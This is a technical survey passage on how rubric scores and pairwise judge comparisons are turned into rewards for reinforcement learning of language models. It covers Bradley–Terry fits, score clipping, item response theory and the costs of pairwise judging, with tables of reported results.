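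The pattern was different on HealthBench, a medical test. Training with absolute scores improved on the starting model by 8.3 per cent, absolute scores with the curriculum by 13.4 per cent, and the full method by 14.6 per cent. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria, such as listing a treatment's side effects, are easier to check, so a judge can score them reliably without comparing two responses. The curriculum accounts for most of the full method's gain over absolute scores alone, although they report no HealthBench run with comparisons alone.

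The FictionBench test favours the full method because it measures pairwise wins, which is close to what the method trains for. In a separate test, three large models graded stories on an absolute scale. Two of them put the full method above absolute-score training, but Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 40.0 out of 100, below both absolute-score training (41.1) and the starting model (40.8). The full method also has the advantage of more judging. For eight responses, it needs 28 comparisons per criterion, while the absolute baseline needs eight scores.

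The gain also depended on training without a drift penalty. When Motwani and colleagues added one, the FictionBench win rate fell to 50.5 per cent, about the same as with no training. They don't report whether a weaker penalty would have kept more of the improvement.

### A Bradley–Terry fit for each criterion

RLVR², which Li and colleagues introduced in September 2026, applies the Bradley–Terry model within the group. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), it turns the judge's scores on each criterion into wins, ties and losses between responses, fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each criterion's results, and averages the utilities. Because the results come from scores, they can't form a cycle. The fits therefore need a penalty, as with the perfectly consistent judges described earlier, and their average should be close to a Borda count.

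Fan and colleagues tested how well such rules recover the correct order of a group of responses. They had a judge model answer yes or no for each response and criterion, and used the log-odds of "yes" as the score. The judges were Mistral-7B and the stronger Qwen3.6-27B. They used two datasets. PointRubric, from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has a correct label for every criterion. For RubricHub-6, they had GPT-6 Astra write responses to prompts with 16 criteria each, kept six responses per prompt, and used a model to label them.

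The table gives the percentage of groups in which every pair was in the right order:

| | Mistral, PointRubric | Mistral, RubricHub-6 | Qwen, PointRubric | Qwen, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | 75.30 | 14.87 | 84.89 | 36.99 |
| Sum of yes-or-no verdicts | 31.41 | 2.30 | 62.83 | 17.17 |
| RLVR² | 65.95 | 13.81 | 84.65 | 38.76 |
| Sum of clipped scores | 77.22 | 16.11 | 85.37 | 42.12 |

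RLVR² did worse than the raw sum in three settings and better in the fourth. Only the first difference is large, at 39 of 417 groups; the others are six, one and ten groups. Summing yes-or-no verdicts did badly partly because it produces many ties, which the test counts as errors when one response is better.

The test favours sums because it counts the criteria each response satisfies, which is an unweighted sum, and defines the better response as the one with the higher count. A Borda count would produce the same order if the judge gave perfect yes-or-no verdicts and equal verdicts counted as ties. In a group of six, a response that satisfied a criterion would then have a Borda score on it 0.6 higher than one that didn't, however many others satisfied it. But real scores are continuous. If two responses both satisfy a criterion and the judge scores them 12.1 and 11.9, a ranking can count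 that difference as a full win, although the test treats the two as equal. If one response did satisfy the criterion better, the ranking might be right and the test wrong.

### Equal weights with unequal effects

Fan and colleagues also explain why a plain sum of scores gets some groups wrong. A judge may be very confident about whether a response has exactly five items and much less confident about whether it is engaging. They define a criterion's *gain* as its average score for responses that satisfy it minus its average score for those that don't. If the developer gives two criteria the same weight but one has twice the gain of the other, that one has twice the influence on the sum.

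With Mistral as the judge on PointRubric, the average gain was 22.0, with a standard deviation of about 9.3. A criterion one standard deviation above the average therefore counted about two and a half times as much as a criterion one standard deviation below it.

To show when this matters, they split the difference between two rewards into three parts. Let *S_i* be the number of criteria that response *i* satisfies, out of *K*, and let *Y_ik* be 1 if it satisfies criterion *k* and 0 if not. If Δ_*k* is the gain of criterion *k* and Δ̄ is the average gain, then

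$$R_i-R_j \;=\; \frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i-S_j)}{K} \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk}) \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk}).$$

The first term depends only on how many more criteria *i* satisfies than *j*. The second is positive if *i* satisfies the criteria with larger gains and negative if *j* does. The third contains the errors ε, the differences between each score and the judge's typical score for a response that does or doesn't satisfy the criterion.

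Suppose three criteria have gains of 6, 6 and 15, every failure scores 0 and there are no other errors. Response V satisfies the first two criteria, and response W satisfies only the third. V should rank higher, but its average score is 4, while W's is 5. The first term favours V by 3 points, and the second favours W by 4.

Rescaling every criterion to the same gain made the rankings of the raw scores worse in all four settings that Fan and colleagues tested. They rescaled using the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. With Qwen on RubricHub-6, the share of groups in the right order fell from 37 to 22 per cent. Dividing by a small gain removes the imbalance but enlarges the errors on that criterion, and the judge is often least reliable on the criteria with small gains. Standardising each criterion before adding the scores could make the rankings worse in a similar way.

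A developer's chosen weights don't solve the problem either. PointRubric assigns a weight of 3 to hard criteria and 1 to soft ones. Fan and colleagues used these weights both to define the correct order and to compute the sums. Compared with equal weights, this lowered accuracy in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two.

### Clipping the scores

Their own method limits how much any one score can affect the reward. It pools all the scores in a group, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and finds each cluster's median. It then raises scores below the low median to that median, lowers scores above the high median to that median, and leaves the rest unchanged. The reward is the average of the adjusted scores. In the example, the medians are 0 and 6, so W's score of 15 becomes 6, and V wins 4 to 2.

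Putting upper and lower limits on the scores, like ranking them, stops one extreme score from deciding the order, but it keeps the distances between moderate scores. This method had the best result in all four settings, though in one of them it ranked only one more group correctly than the next-best method. Almost all the benefit came from the upper limit. The method ranked 1,007 of 1,964 groups correctly with both limits and 1,004 with the upper limit alone.

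Fan and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with GRPO, using three kinds of reward and three runs for each. WritingBench scores writing from 10 to 100:

| Reward | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 43.3 |
| Sum of raw scores | 45.8 |
| Sum of the judge's probabilities of "yes" | 48.5 |
| Sum of clipped scores | 52.2 |

RLVR² was not used in training, so its weaker results in the ranking test may not carry over. The probabilities, for example, ranked groups about as accurately as the raw scores with the judge used for this training (85.1 against 84.9 per cent on PointRubric and 36.1 against 37.0 on RubricHub-6), but training with them worked better by 2.7 points. GRPO uses the spacing of the rewards as well as their order, and probabilities, like ranks, limit the effect of extreme scores.

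### Criteria as test questions

Another approach treats a rubric like an exam. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, assume that each response has one hidden quality *z*, and that each criterion *j* has a difficulty *b_j* and a discrimination *a_j*, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good responses from bad ones. The probability that the response satisfies the criterion is

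$$P(\text{pass}) \;=\; \Phi\big(a_j\,(z-b_j)\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The reward is the value of *z* that best explains all the verdicts, given a prior distribution that favours values near zero. A small network predicts the difficulties and discriminations from the text of the prompt and the criteria.

This method is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. Replacing Φ with the logistic function and setting every discrimination to 1 turns the formula into a Bradley–Terry contest between a response and a criterion. The method is also close to a weighted sum. Yazdani and colleagues prove that with the logistic function, it ranks responses by the sum of the discriminations of the criteria they satisfy.

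With the normal curve, the reward also depends on the difficulty of the criteria. Suppose two criteria have discriminations of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2, and the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. A response that satisfies only the easier criterion gets a reward of about 0.43, and one that satisfies only the harder criterion gets 0.61. An unweighted sum would give both responses one point.

Yazdani and colleagues trained three models on medical, scientific and general prompts, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Qwen3.5-4B satisfied 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria with the new reward than with GRPO on ordinary rubric points. The differences for the other two models were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result comes from one training run, so the evidence that the new reward improves responses is weak.

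The evidence that the method makes judging more efficient is stronger. It can estimate which criteria are most informative about the current group and ask the judge about those first. With half the criteria, it scored within 0.1 points of GRPO with the full rubric, whereas GRPO with a random half scored 2.3 points lower than with the full rubric. Judging only the selected half cut total training time per step by 24 to 29 per cent on the two datasets that were timed.

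The main assumption is that all criteria measure the same quality, so a better response is more likely to satisfy each of them. That is plausible for a list of facts that a medical answer should include, but much less so for candour and kindness, or for completeness and brevity, where satisfying one criterion can make the other harder to meet. The model would then treat a trade-off as a mixture of good and bad performance on a single scale. Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several hidden qualities for such rubrics, but the developer would then need a way to combine them.

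### The cost of judging every pair

Comparisons are worth the effort only if judges compare more accurately than they score. Yu tested this with two Gemini models that judged written descriptions of simulated Moon landings. When the models scored each landing from 0 to 10, the weaker model gave the better of two landings the higher score 57 per cent of the time and the stronger model 55 per cent, counting ties as half right. About half the pairs were tied. When the models compared two landings directly, they were right 65 and 66 per cent of the time, respectively. Accuracy was close to chance in every format when two landings were nearly equal.

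Correct verdicts on each criterion nevertheless contain more information than comparisons. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that a developer can work out which response wins from the verdicts, but can't recover the verdicts from the winner. Comparisons are therefore most useful when the criteria are hard to apply to one response at a time, as with the story criteria in *Rubric Curriculum RL*.

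The number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. *MatrixReward* (2026), which also records each response's win rate on every criterion, describes two ways of collecting the comparisons: asking about each criterion separately, or asking for the verdicts on all criteria in one request. For one prompt with ten criteria, the number of requests to the judge is:

| | 8 responses | 16 responses |
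|---|---|---|
| One overall score per response | 8 | 16 |
| One verdict per response and criterion | 80 | 160 |
| Each pair, all criteria together | 28 | 120 |
| Each pair, each criterion separately | 280 | 1,200 |

Judges may also favour whichever response they read first. *MatrixReward* can correct for this by judging each pair in both orders, which doubles the values in the last two rows.

To avoid judging every pair of responses, Motwani and colleagues suggest a Swiss tournament, as in chess, where each round pairs responses with similar results so far. For eight responses, three to five rounds would take 12 to 20 comparisons instead of 28. Since each response is then compared with a different set of others, a Bradley–Terry fit is fairer than a raw count of wins.

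A judge can also rank a whole group in one request. In Yu's test this was 64 per cent accurate, against 66 per cent for direct comparison. Ranking a group may work less well for long responses, which are harder to compare than the short descriptions of landings in that test.

Yu lists Pref-GRPO, which rewards text-to-image models for their win rate within the group, and ArenaRL, which rewards language-model agents in a similar way. Neither method fits a reward model. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has a judge compare responses to open-ended prompts under a rubric adapted to them, and describes tournament ranking as a remedy for scores that no longer separate the responses.

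### A group of bad responses still has a winner

Every comparison method loses the absolute level of quality. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which uses comparisons to train coding agents, notes that neither pairwise nor group rankings provide a quality scale that holds across tasks. The average win rate in any group is one half, so a developer can't tell from the reward whether the model is improving.

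GRPO's standardised rewards also lose some of this information, but the two approaches differ clearly when all the responses fail. An automatic check of the answer amounts to a rubric with one criterion, as Gunjal and colleagues point out, so eight wrong answers all get a reward of 0 and give GRPO no training signal. A ranking without ties still gives the best of the eight an advantage of 2, and training makes four of the wrong answers more likely.

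Rewarding wrong answers by rank can be useful if the best one is closer to being right. It does harm if the order is random or reflects something irrelevant. When eight answers are equally bad, a judge with a slight preference for length will rank them by length, and the model will learn to write longer wrong answers.

Putting correctness first doesn't remove the problem. If only one answer out of eight is correct, G3PO ranks it first but also gives the next three wrong answers positive advantages. When Pronesti and colleagues trained for three times as long as usual, the average reasoning score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 while accuracy fell by 0.5 points. GRPO with the sum of the two rewards did worse. Its reasoning score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 while accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

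In one of Yu's experiments, comparisons within bad groups failed completely. A simulated lander had to come down on the left half of its pad, and a language model judged the attempts. Before training, the judge picked a left landing over a right one 98 per cent of the time. But early in training, almost every comparison was between two crashes, which the judge couldn't tell apart reliably. All five runs ended with the lander crashing every time. After Yu added speeds and leg contact to the descriptions, the lander nearly always came down on the correct side when it didn't crash, but it landed in only 27 per cent of attempts. When trained on error-free comparisons, it landed in 92 per cent.

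Win rates also don't reflect the size of rare losses. In another of Yu's examples, one option always gives a reward of 0, while a second gives 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise. The second wins 90 per cent of comparisons, but its average reward is −1.1. The same pattern arises with a chatbot that is usually slightly more helpful but occasionally gives dangerous advice. Switching back to GRPO wouldn't help, as it also led to the worse option in all 20 of Yu's runs. Only advantages that kept the raw size of the rewards led to the better one.

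Developers can restore some of the missing information by letting an absolute check set the main reward and using relative judgements only for small adjustments. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* does this for coding agents by comparing each attempt with others that had the same test result and limiting the size of the adjustment. A failed program can then gain only a little from being better than other failed programs. This method requires a check that the developer trusts, and no such check exists for essays and most advice.
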